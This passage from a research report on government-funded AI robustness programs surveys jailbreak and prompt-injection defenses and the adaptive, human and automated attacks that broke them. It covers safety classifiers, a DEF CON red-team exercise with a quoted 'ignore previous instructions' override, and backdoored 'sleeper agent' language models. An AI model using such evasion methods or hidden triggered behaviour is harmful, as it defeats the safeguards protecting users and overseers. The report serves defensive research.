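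Defense money helped pay for this attack. The acknowledgments list DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation, along with computing resources from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They do not mention GARD. The DARPA agreement appears to date from 2015, judging by its number, four years before GARD began.

### Image defenses on language models

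*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested three standard ideas from image research against the attack by Zou and colleagues: detecting attacks, cleaning up the input, and training the model on attacks. The paper names no funder.

Their detector used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

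log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)].

Here n is the number of word pieces, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to piece i given the pieces before it. The perplexity is 20 if every piece has a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if every piece has a probability of 1 in 10,000, as might happen with gibberish.

A version of the filter that checked ten pieces of text at a time caught all the attack strings, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary requests, which is far too many for a public chatbot. When the researchers added low perplexity to the attacker's goals, the attack program had difficulty finding text that was both natural and effective. An image attacker can normally meet two such goals easily. With strings of ten pieces, its best length, the text attack worked 52% of the time and passed the filter 32% of the time.

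To clean up the input, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before the target model read it. This cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without an attack, but lowered the quality of responses to ordinary requests by about 10%. The researchers also found a prompt that made a paraphraser reproduce an attack string exactly, so an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can get around this defense. A gentler change, splitting words into unusual pieces, lowered the success rate on Vicuna only to 52%. It also made Vicuna comply with 11% of harmful requests that contained no attack string, up from 6%.

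Adversarial training, the most reliable defense for images, reduced the attack's success rate only from 96% to 95%. This was only a partial test of the method. Making one attack string could take hours on several graphics processors, so the researchers could not generate new attacks at every training step, as Mądry and colleagues had done. They instead used harmful prompts that people had written.

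Jain and colleagues estimated that existing text attacks needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input, and argued that a defense is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. They also warned that a better search method could remove this advantage. Newer attacks soon did so for perplexity filters by producing natural-looking text that got past them.

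One defense came with a proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed a procedure called erase-and-check. For strings added to the end of a request, it works like this:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole request.
2. Remove the last word piece and run the filter again.
3. Repeat this up to a chosen number of removals, such as 20.
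4. Reject the request if the filter finds any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request, and an attacker adds 15 pieces to disguise it. After 15 removals, only the original request remains, and the filter catches it regardless of which pieces the attacker added. With Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was certified to catch 92% of harmful requests with up to 20 added pieces, and it accepted 97% of harmless ones. A small classifier trained for the task raised these figures to 100% and 98%, although its training examples came from the same collection as the harmful test requests.

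The procedure gets much slower if the attacker can add text somewhere other than the end of the prompt. If the attacker can add up to 20 pieces at the end, the procedure takes 21 checks. If the added block can be anywhere in a prompt of 100 pieces, it takes about 2,000 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 pieces throughout the prompt, it takes about 7 × 10²⁰. The proof also does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, because erasing pieces would not restore a request that the filter recognizes.

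This is a clear case of GARD money supporting language model safety. The acknowledgments list GARD, the National Science Foundation, Army and Navy research offices, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and several companies. The defense also resembles what DARPA asked for in 2019 because it stops a whole class of attacks, but that class excludes most of what a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot would write.

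### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

By 2025, researchers had proposed many more defenses, often reporting that almost no attacks succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of the people who had broken image defenses in 2018 and 2020.

They used four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients, and the second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write higher-scoring attacks. The third kept the most successful prompts and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 people. In each case, the attacker tried something, saw how well it worked, and adjusted the next attempt.

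| Approach | Defense | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test for injected instructions | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
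| | MELON | 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same without the defense. The other rates come from several benchmarks, so they do not show which defense is strongest.

The failures resemble those of earlier image defenses. Only 2% of a fixed set of known attacks got past MetaSecAlign, but an attack that adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. The prompting defenses had let through as few as 1% of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that researchers were testing language model defenses less rigorously than image researchers had tested theirs a decade earlier.

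Circuit Breakers had seemed especially promising because it targets the internal signals that lead to harmful outputs rather than the wording of the request. Its 100% failure rate suggests that attackers can find wordings that avoid those signals. Nasr and colleagues compared the training-based defenses to early adversarial training on images, which also failed because it used weak or fixed attacks. Nobody has a method of searching for text attacks that is as fast and reliable as the one that solved this problem for images.

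MELON defends against prompt injection by running an agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless task. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it read rather than the user. The automated attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. An attacker who did know could write instructions that took effect only in the first run, which raised the success rate to 95%.

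People did even better than the programs. In a selected set of tests, the human participants collectively broke every defense, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't mean that a typical person is a better attacker, but it does show that a creative person can break a defense that withstands the best automated attack.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker advantages. They did not limit computing power, and when testing filters, they gave the search program the filter's confidence score for each decision. An outsider attacking a commercial product would often have fewer resources and less information. The success rates are therefore good evidence that the defenses have weaknesses, but poor estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues still thought filters were worth using because they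 stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Better filters

Anthropic has reported better results from filters trained for a narrow purpose. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a system to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works like this:

1. Write a "constitution," a list of rules about which content is allowed and which is not. For example, recipes for mustard are fine, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
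2. Have a language model write many example requests and responses of both kinds.
3. Translate and reword these examples, including in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Train one classifier to check what users send and another to check the model's response as it appears.

The developer can add rules and generate new examples when a new type of attack appears. Anthropic designed its filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that each work on most questions in a dangerous field. Someone trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers, so a trick that works only once is less useful.

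Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how outsiders tested an early version of the defense. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but it rejected too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

A revised version fixed much of this. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computing power.

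Anthropic then put a version online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

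*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system designed to address two weaknesses that testers had found. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless by itself. The new system uses an "exchange classifier," which reads the response together with the request. A disguised answer is much easier to recognize when the classifier also has the instructions for disguising it.

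Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half as high, but two cases are too few to be sure of an improvement. If it had been no better than the older system, testers would still have found two or fewer about one time in five. The four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only one that worked as fully on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

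Because the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older filters, the team then made checking cheaper. Their final system first uses a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's own internal signals:

p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of signals at one point in the text, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated these signals, so the check takes almost no extra computation. During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over several neighboring word pieces so that one alarming word would not trigger it. If the probe flags the text, a second stage combines the probe with a larger classifier.

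This system used one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. When Anthropic ran it on real conversations, it flagged 0.05% of them. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the filter is hard to beat within its narrow field, but not that it is impossible. Testers in the reward program had also failed to find a fully universal jailbreak for an earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the program later found some using automated tools.

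Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a worse model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When researchers put the questions through two jailbreaks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49% right. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a skilled attacker could find another that reduces accuracy less.

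### Higher costs and remaining holes

Automated attacks have since gotten past some of these filters. On February 17, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, introduced a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), it was the first fully automated method to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It also beat the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from human-written attacks. The attacker only needs to see whether the filter flags each attempt, without access to the model's weights or the filter's confidence scores.

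Keeping a filter's details secret is therefore not enough to protect it. But an attack that learns from flags is likely to trigger many of them, so a company that watches for repeatedly flagged accounts might stop it. Anthropic had already suggested this kind of monitoring after its public test. Monitoring would be much less useful if the attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

The best overall evidence on jailbreaks comes from the AI Security Institute's tests of different companies' models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain types of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Davies gave the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one.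 Protection varied widely between models, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Companies have since released more capable models, but these are not necessarily better protected. Davies reported that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

Going from 10 minutes to 7 hours is real progress. It will discourage the merely curious and give the company more time to notice an attack. It is a much smaller obstacle to a well-funded group, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it themselves. Rando and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2025, accepting that newer models might be harder to attack on average but arguing that worst-case security had barely improved.

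Prompt injection remains a serious problem too. The AI Security Institute reported that a test of AI agents with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That number depends on how many people attacked the agents and how often, so it is not a success rate. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues better show how weak the published defenses were. They succeeded at least 95% of the time against several defenses designed to protect agents.

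Developers can fix some of these vulnerabilities by limiting what an agent can do. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. If the software around the model sends nothing until the user approves the recipient and the text, a hidden instruction to forward private files will fail even if the model obeys it. The attacker cannot get around this with better wording, because the protection does not depend on the model recognizing the attack. But the assistant saves less time if the user has to read and approve every message, and hidden text could still make it summarize an email falsely. Limits on tools also do little against jailbreaks, because the user has what they wanted once the model writes the answer.

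## Why did defense funders turn to red-teaming and evaluation?

Defense funders had different reasons for turning to red-teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs attack it. DARPA wanted to know whether attacks that work in a laboratory would matter on a battlefield. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to evaluate language models they had not trained. The shift was only partial, and by 2026 DARPA was again planning to fund research on making models more robust.

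GARD had wound down roughly on schedule by March 2025, when DARPA asked for proposals for SABER, which attacks AI systems. DARPA had by then also announced AIQ, its program on mathematical guarantees, so the request for SABER doesn't necessarily mean the agency had lost faith in defenses. At IARPA, the old and new work overlapped. A report by Hansen for the news site MeriTalk listed both TrojAI and BENGAL, a newer program on the flaws of language models, among the 12 current programs of one IARPA office.

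### Attacking a vehicle and a drone

SABER's targets are a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out language models. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that SABER excluded them because companies were already red-teaming language models, but not the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

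DARPA's main argument for the program is that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) makes a milder claim, that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings. That is easier to defend, since RAND had already tested patches outdoors. DARPA can also speak publicly only about demonstrations it knows of and can discuss, and an enemy who had fooled a military system would have good reason to keep quiet.

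Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model," when an attacker has many other ways in. DARPA identified eight points of attack:

- Before the system is in use, an attacker could alter the places where developers collect training data, break into the database that stores it, or tamper with the model itself.
- During use, an attacker could interfere with a sensor, corrupt the link that carries its data, degrade the feed that reaches the model, or put an adversarial patch or backdoor trigger in view.
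- An attacker could also probe the model to learn how it works or to reconstruct its training data.

The red team can combine printed patches and other attacks on AI with ordinary hacking and electronic warfare, such as jamming, as long as the attack makes the AI fail. Hacking a camera to corrupt the images that reach the vehicle's software counts, but a cyberattack on the command network does not. DARPA wrote that nobody had yet combined all these methods. The slide on the Pentagon's lack of adequate tools for this work includes a picture from the documentation of ART, the attack library that GARD had helped to improve, so GARD's tools were evidently not enough.

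DARPA planned a nine-month exercise for each machine, with experiments lasting at least a week at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first exercise, the vehicle has to drive itself across difficult terrain while the red team tries to confuse its perception, and the main measure is its average speed. In the second, the drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control, and the main measure is how many it completes.

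The ground vehicle may carry cameras, heat sensors, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors, so SABER could supply some of the missing evidence about attacks on combined systems. The organizers will also vary the attackers' access to the model, from full access to a "hidden-box" condition in which they presumably cannot even query it.

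### Scoring the attackers

GARD's main scores measured how much accuracy a defense recovered. SABER scores the red team instead, using this formula:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), where P = N/B.

B is the system's performance without an attack, and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added to P. The θ values are weights that add up to 1. DARPA calls P "performance degradation," but by this definition it is the share of performance that remains. A strong attack has a low P, which raises R.

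Suppose the vehicle averages 10 mph without an attack and 8 mph under attack, so P is 0.8. If T is 0.7, C is 0.6 and each weight is one third, then

R = 1 / [(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3] = 1 / 0.7 = 1.43.

The first experiment sets the baseline for R. DARPA wants R to be 10% higher in the second experiment, 20% higher in the third and 40% higher in the fourth. In this illustration, the last target is 2.0. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to 2 mph, which lowers P to 0.2. It could also leave the vehicle at 8 mph and find a quicker and cheaper way to mount the same attack, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3. Both results score 2.0, although the vehicle is nearly useless in the first case and only slightly slower in the second. Readers need to see P separately to know how vulnerable the vehicle is.

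The baseline may also be easy to beat. DARPA told bidders that it expected little or no capability from them at the first experiment, one month into the exercise. A red team could improve on that by 40% and still be weak, which can make a vulnerable vehicle look safe.

The slides contain two apparent errors. For the drone, they define N as the mission failure rate. An attack that caused more failures would then raise P and lower R, which would reduce the red team's score. The slides also present 1/R as a proxy for security risk, although 1/R falls as attacks become more damaging, faster and cheaper. DARPA may have since corrected both, but readers of any final scores will need to know which definitions it used.

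Even so, counting an attack's time and cost improves on much of the earlier research, because an attack that takes months to prepare is a different threat from one a soldier can set up in an afternoon, even if both stop the vehicle.

SABER also reversed two of GARD's rules. GARD told its teams to rely on published attacks and kept military systems out of the research, whereas SABER pays for new attacks on systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. This makes the results more relevant to the military but harder for anyone else to check, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

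DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise, so people outside the program can't yet tell whether the attacks work in the field. DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the known contracts came later. It awarded Lockheed Martin about $4.7 million on February 1, 2026, and BAE Systems $3.9 million at about the same time, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If that schedule began in February, the first exercise will run until about the end of February 2027.

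### Testing other people's language models

The best-known red-teaming exercise of this period had civilian backing. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes how the White House's science office helped the organizers design the challenges. The companies that made the chatbots would receive the data to improve their models.

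According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organizers' summary, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the companies, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for grading. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots’ weaknesses. Here’s what they found* gives these success rates:

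| What participants tried to get from the chatbot | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty math | 76% |
| False geographic information | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection for stereotypes | 40% |
| A claim that some people are less valuable than others | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

More than half of the attempts to extract a hidden credit card number or gain access to a fictitious company's network also succeeded. By contrast, telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed all 580 times. The most reliable method was asking a question that contained a false claim. When one participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

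These rates cover only the attempts that people chose to submit, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because some supplied research models with little safety training, others supplied complete systems with extra protection, and the data did not identify which company's model produced which answer. The exercise was more useful for finding types of failure. Many of these needed no attacker, because someone who sincerely believes a false claim can mislead a chatbot just as a tester can.

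The Pentagon's own exercises covered bias and error as well as deliberate attacks. In January 2024, its AI office, CDAO, opened a "bias bounty," a public contest to find unknown risks in language models, starting with open-source chatbots. MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024) reports that participants needed no coding experience. According to DefenseScoop, the prizes totaled $24,000, far less than the budget of a research program like GARD.

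CDAO then worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organize the DEF CON event, to test language models for two possible medical uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular models using fictional patients. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reports that the testers recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A Pentagon spokesperson said some involved demographics but gave little further detail and did not name the models.

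CDAO planned to turn the exercise's results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors' products, and it was writing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar tests. The count of 800 findings does not show how often the models failed or how serious the failures were.

IARPA's BENGAL program combines testing with repair. In *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a description for bidders, IARPA asked for something like a virus scanner that would work on different language models and versions. The four topics were bias, made-up answers, leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or poisoned sources. The current program page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, no longer lists bias as a separate topic.

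Testing a model one answer at a time can miss leaks, because a user might ask ten questions, each with a harmless answer, and combine the answers to work out a secret. IARPA wanted methods that estimate from a series of questions whether a user is doing this. It also wanted ways to make a trained model "unlearn" a sensitive document without damaging the rest of its knowledge; filtering the model's outputs would not qualify.

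BENGAL's teams design their own tests and Los Alamos National Laboratory independently checks the results, whereas in GARD a government evaluator designed the scenarios. IARPA's arrangement makes sense for such varied problems, but it will make the teams' results harder to compare. The five lead organizations are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. IARPA describes the program as a two-year effort beginning in 2026, so it has had little time to produce results.

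### What explains the shift?

DARPA said it started SABER because nobody had measured how much risk these attacks pose in military operations. This is the best-documented explanation, and it makes sense. A defense can require money and computing power and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A commander cannot tell whether it is worth using without some idea of how often attacks would succeed in the field, and GARD was not designed to estimate that.

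ChatGPT's release in November 2022 explains much of the work on language models. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) opens with the arrival of these models and presents BENGAL as a response to their problems. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, linked the bias bounty to the department's "current focus on risks associated with LLMs." But the release can't explain why SABER chose a ground vehicle and a drone.

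According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one organizer's history of the DEF CON event, a few companies were interested in public testing before ChatGPT came out, but none were afterward, when people were publicizing its failures every day. By the end of January 2023, the organizers had decided to cancel the event. A trial event in March and support from the White House revived the plan.

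Government policy also called for testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies building the most advanced models to red-team them and report the results to the government. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. But the order can explain only part of the funders' interest, because it came after the DEF CON event and ten days after IARPA's description of BENGAL, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, two months before DARPA's call for SABER. The order may have encouraged the Pentagon's exercises with chatbots, but it and the first programs were probably responses to the same concerns.

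The repeated failure of defenses may have influenced the officials who planned SABER and BENGAL, but this explanation is mostly an inference. Neither DARPA's argument for SABER nor IARPA's for BENGAL relies on it. Researchers had already broken many defenses by 2019, and DARPA concluded at the time that it should fund better ones. TrojAI's final report did recommend AI red teams, after the program's detectors had done badly on its harder language model test, but the report appeared in 2026, too late to have inspired SABER.

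Another likely cause is that the government increasingly uses models that companies have trained. The funders stated part of this reasoning. CDAO wanted its medical data to help it judge vendors, and IARPA warned bidders that a language model's designers might have built threats into it on purpose. A buyer usually cannot retrain a company's closed model to make it more robust, so testing is a natural response. But neither agency said that this was why it chose testing over defenses. IARPA had also expressed the same worry about other people's models when it launched TrojAI in 2019, so this cause explains why the government needs outside tests better than it explains when funders turned to them.

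### A partial return to robustness

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness." DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed the program, AI Forge, in close collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that works on AI testing and standards. AI Forge launched on June 1, 2026, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). It has five research challenges each in interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), AI control, and adversarial robustness.

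DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to the challenges, argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is less convincing for chatbot security, because AI companies have an obvious interest in protecting their own products, and Anthropic has put a lot of work into its filters. Companies have less reason to study how a group of military AI agents should behave after an enemy takes over one of them. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026.

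This table compares the five robustness challenges with what DARPA asked for in 2019:

| AI Forge challenge | Goal | Closest part of GARD's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Limit the harm from poisoned data, even if nobody can find it | Defenses against poisoning and backdoors |
| Adaptive attackers | Notice when an attacker is probing a system, and respond while it is running | Defenses that adapt during an attack, planned for Phase 3 |
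| Multi-agent systems | Keep a group of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them | No equivalent |
| Continual learning | Protect models that keep learning from new data during use | Partly covered by work on poisoning |
| Credible benchmarks | Create tests reliable enough to support decisions about deployment | Testbed and realistic scenarios |

In the first challenge, DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee clean data at the scale of the internet. It notes that a small, constant number of malicious files can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues had found. It asks researchers to provably limit the influence of suspect data, or to detect a backdoor's effects without finding the files that caused it.

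The challenge on adaptive attackers has a more modest goal than GARD, which aimed to stop whole classes of attack. The goal is to develop defenses that make attacks require more resources without making the system too hard to use. DARPA expects the attacker to be another AI system that can send thousands of probes per second, so a defense that needs a person to review each alarm would be too slow.

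DARPA still sets bold goals. In its AI Forge guide, it calls for groups of agents that are "architecturally incapable of being manipulated" into catastrophic failures. This is narrower than GARD's original goal of AI that nobody can deceive, because it covers only catastrophes, but it is still an absolute standard for a problem that researchers have barely begun to study. DARPA also assumes in the guide that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, although an enemy could use the stream of new data to corrupt the model gradually.

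AI Forge puts less emphasis on theory than GARD did. One of GARD's three objectives was to explain what makes models vulnerable. None of AI Forge's five robustness challenges is devoted to that question, although several call for proofs or verifiable limits. The guide also gives no numerical targets for the challenges. GARD's targets had serious flaws, but by setting them DARPA committed in advance to a definition of success.

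The projects are also short. DARPA planned to offer universities $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year, while GARD ran for about four years. A year is enough to build a benchmark or test a defense, but it leaves little time to develop a new theory. DARPA will also revise the challenges every six months, which should keep the program from working on outdated threats but could make progress harder to judge.

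AI Forge's return to robustness is still mostly a plan. DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses, but these were not yet proposals for specific projects. A nonprofit-run forum of companies, universities and agencies is supposed to choose and fund the work. As of late October 2026, DARPA's program page listed no awards.

### Finding faults and fixing them

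Critics of this emphasis can object that testing finds faults without fixing them. That objection readily applies to SABER, which DARPA told bidders "is not interested in defense." Making the vehicle or drone more robust is outside the program's scope, though the red team will share what it learns with their developers. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also saw open questions about what red-teaming can do to make AI systems safer. It said the 2024 DEF CON exercise had moved away from collecting one-off prompts that fool several models. Participants instead worked on how to report flaws in a single model, which is closer to what a developer needs to fix them.

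Nobody can judge a defense without a credible test. Many of the broken defenses for image classifiers and language models had looked strong in weaker tests. Funding such a defense can do harm if it persuades people to trust a vulnerable system. Following this reasoning, AI Forge's challenge on benchmarks calls for common measures of performance under adaptive attack and for ways to turn red-team findings into repeatable tests.

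This is a good argument for testing first, but someone still has to fix what the tests find. When testers found ways around Anthropic's filters, the company could fix them because it owned both the filters and the model. A military hospital that finds bias in a company's closed model can only restrict what staff use it for, ask the company for a fix, or buy another model. SABER's developers and testers are in a similar position. The partners DARPA named to take over SABER's methods include the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command. They can show that a vehicle is vulnerable, but its manufacturer would still need the money, and probably an order from the military, to make it safer.

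## What did alignment researchers take from this research, and what did they pass over?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, took two main ideas from adversarial machine learning. They planted backdoors in models to practice finding and removing hidden bad behavior, and they tried adversarial training to prevent rare but disastrous mistakes. They made little use of robustness certificates, defenses against adversarial patches, or image leaderboards.

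Alignment researchers took their ideas mostly from the wider field of adversarial machine learning, and their work shows few signs of influence from GARD or TrojAI. Four of the main studies described below name a source of funding or computing power, and none of the four mentions either program.

### Backdoors as practice cases

TrojAI treated a backdoor as sabotage by an enemy. Alignment researchers worry more about a model that picks up a harmful habit during training and shows it only in situations its testers never tried. Methods for finding such habits are hard to test on ordinary models, because nobody knows which models have them. Researchers who plant a backdoor know what the model will do and when, so they can check whether a method finds it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe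 backdoors as a challenging but concrete exercise in debugging a model.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues designed a backdoor that made a language model behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Such a model could behave well throughout training and testing, then change once the date arrived. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior, so their result does not show that ordinary training would produce it, but it suggests that such behavior, once present, might persist through later safety training.

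Public contests used planted backdoors too. In TrojAI's early rounds, the main task was to detect whether a model contained a trojan. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at a leading machine learning conference in 2022, also had tracks on designing and analyzing trojans in image classifiers. At most 18 teams entered its detection track, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later European Space Agency contest. The challenge's resemblance to TrojAI doesn't prove that its organizers took the idea from the program.

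The 2023 edition moved to language models. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, each leading to a specific output, then gave contestants the outputs and asked them to work out the triggers. They scored the guesses on how often they produced the right output and on recall, which measured how closely they matched the real triggers.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one contestant's results. The best run used the text attack by Zou and colleagues, which DARPA had helped fund outside GARD. It produced the right output 98.7% of the time, but its recall of the real triggers was only 0.167. Random sentences resembling known triggers had a recall of about 0.14 because they happened to share some words with the real ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that recovering the real triggers was much harder than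 forcing the outputs.

Many different texts can evidently lead a model to the same output, much as natural trojans caused false alarms in TrojAI's detectors. An auditor who finds one of these texts has proved that the model can misbehave, but still doesn't know what would make it do so in practice. The contest was also easier than a real audit because it supplied a list of the bad outputs, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

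### Training against rare disasters

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted a model that would never make a certain kind of mistake. They reasoned that good average performance was not enough, because a single failure by a powerful AI system could be catastrophic. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed the project, and Redwood paid for it.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that injured a character. They trained the classifier like this:

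1. Train a first version on about 166,000 story excerpts that people had labeled.
2. Pay contractors to write injuries that the classifier fails to notice.
3. Have GPT-3, a language model, reword these examples to make thousands more.
4. Give the contractors a tool that highlights the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggests replacements that would help fool it.
5. Retrain the classifier after each round of attacks.

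There was no perturbation budget. The contractors could write anything, because the aim was to rule out every possible failure.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors' average time to find a new mistake rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary excerpts, however, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. At that rate, it would miss about 800 in a million. Even this rate depended on a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

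In September 2022, Redwood Research published a franker assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that the project had fallen "well short" of its target and that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes of searching, a team member had found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it pass.

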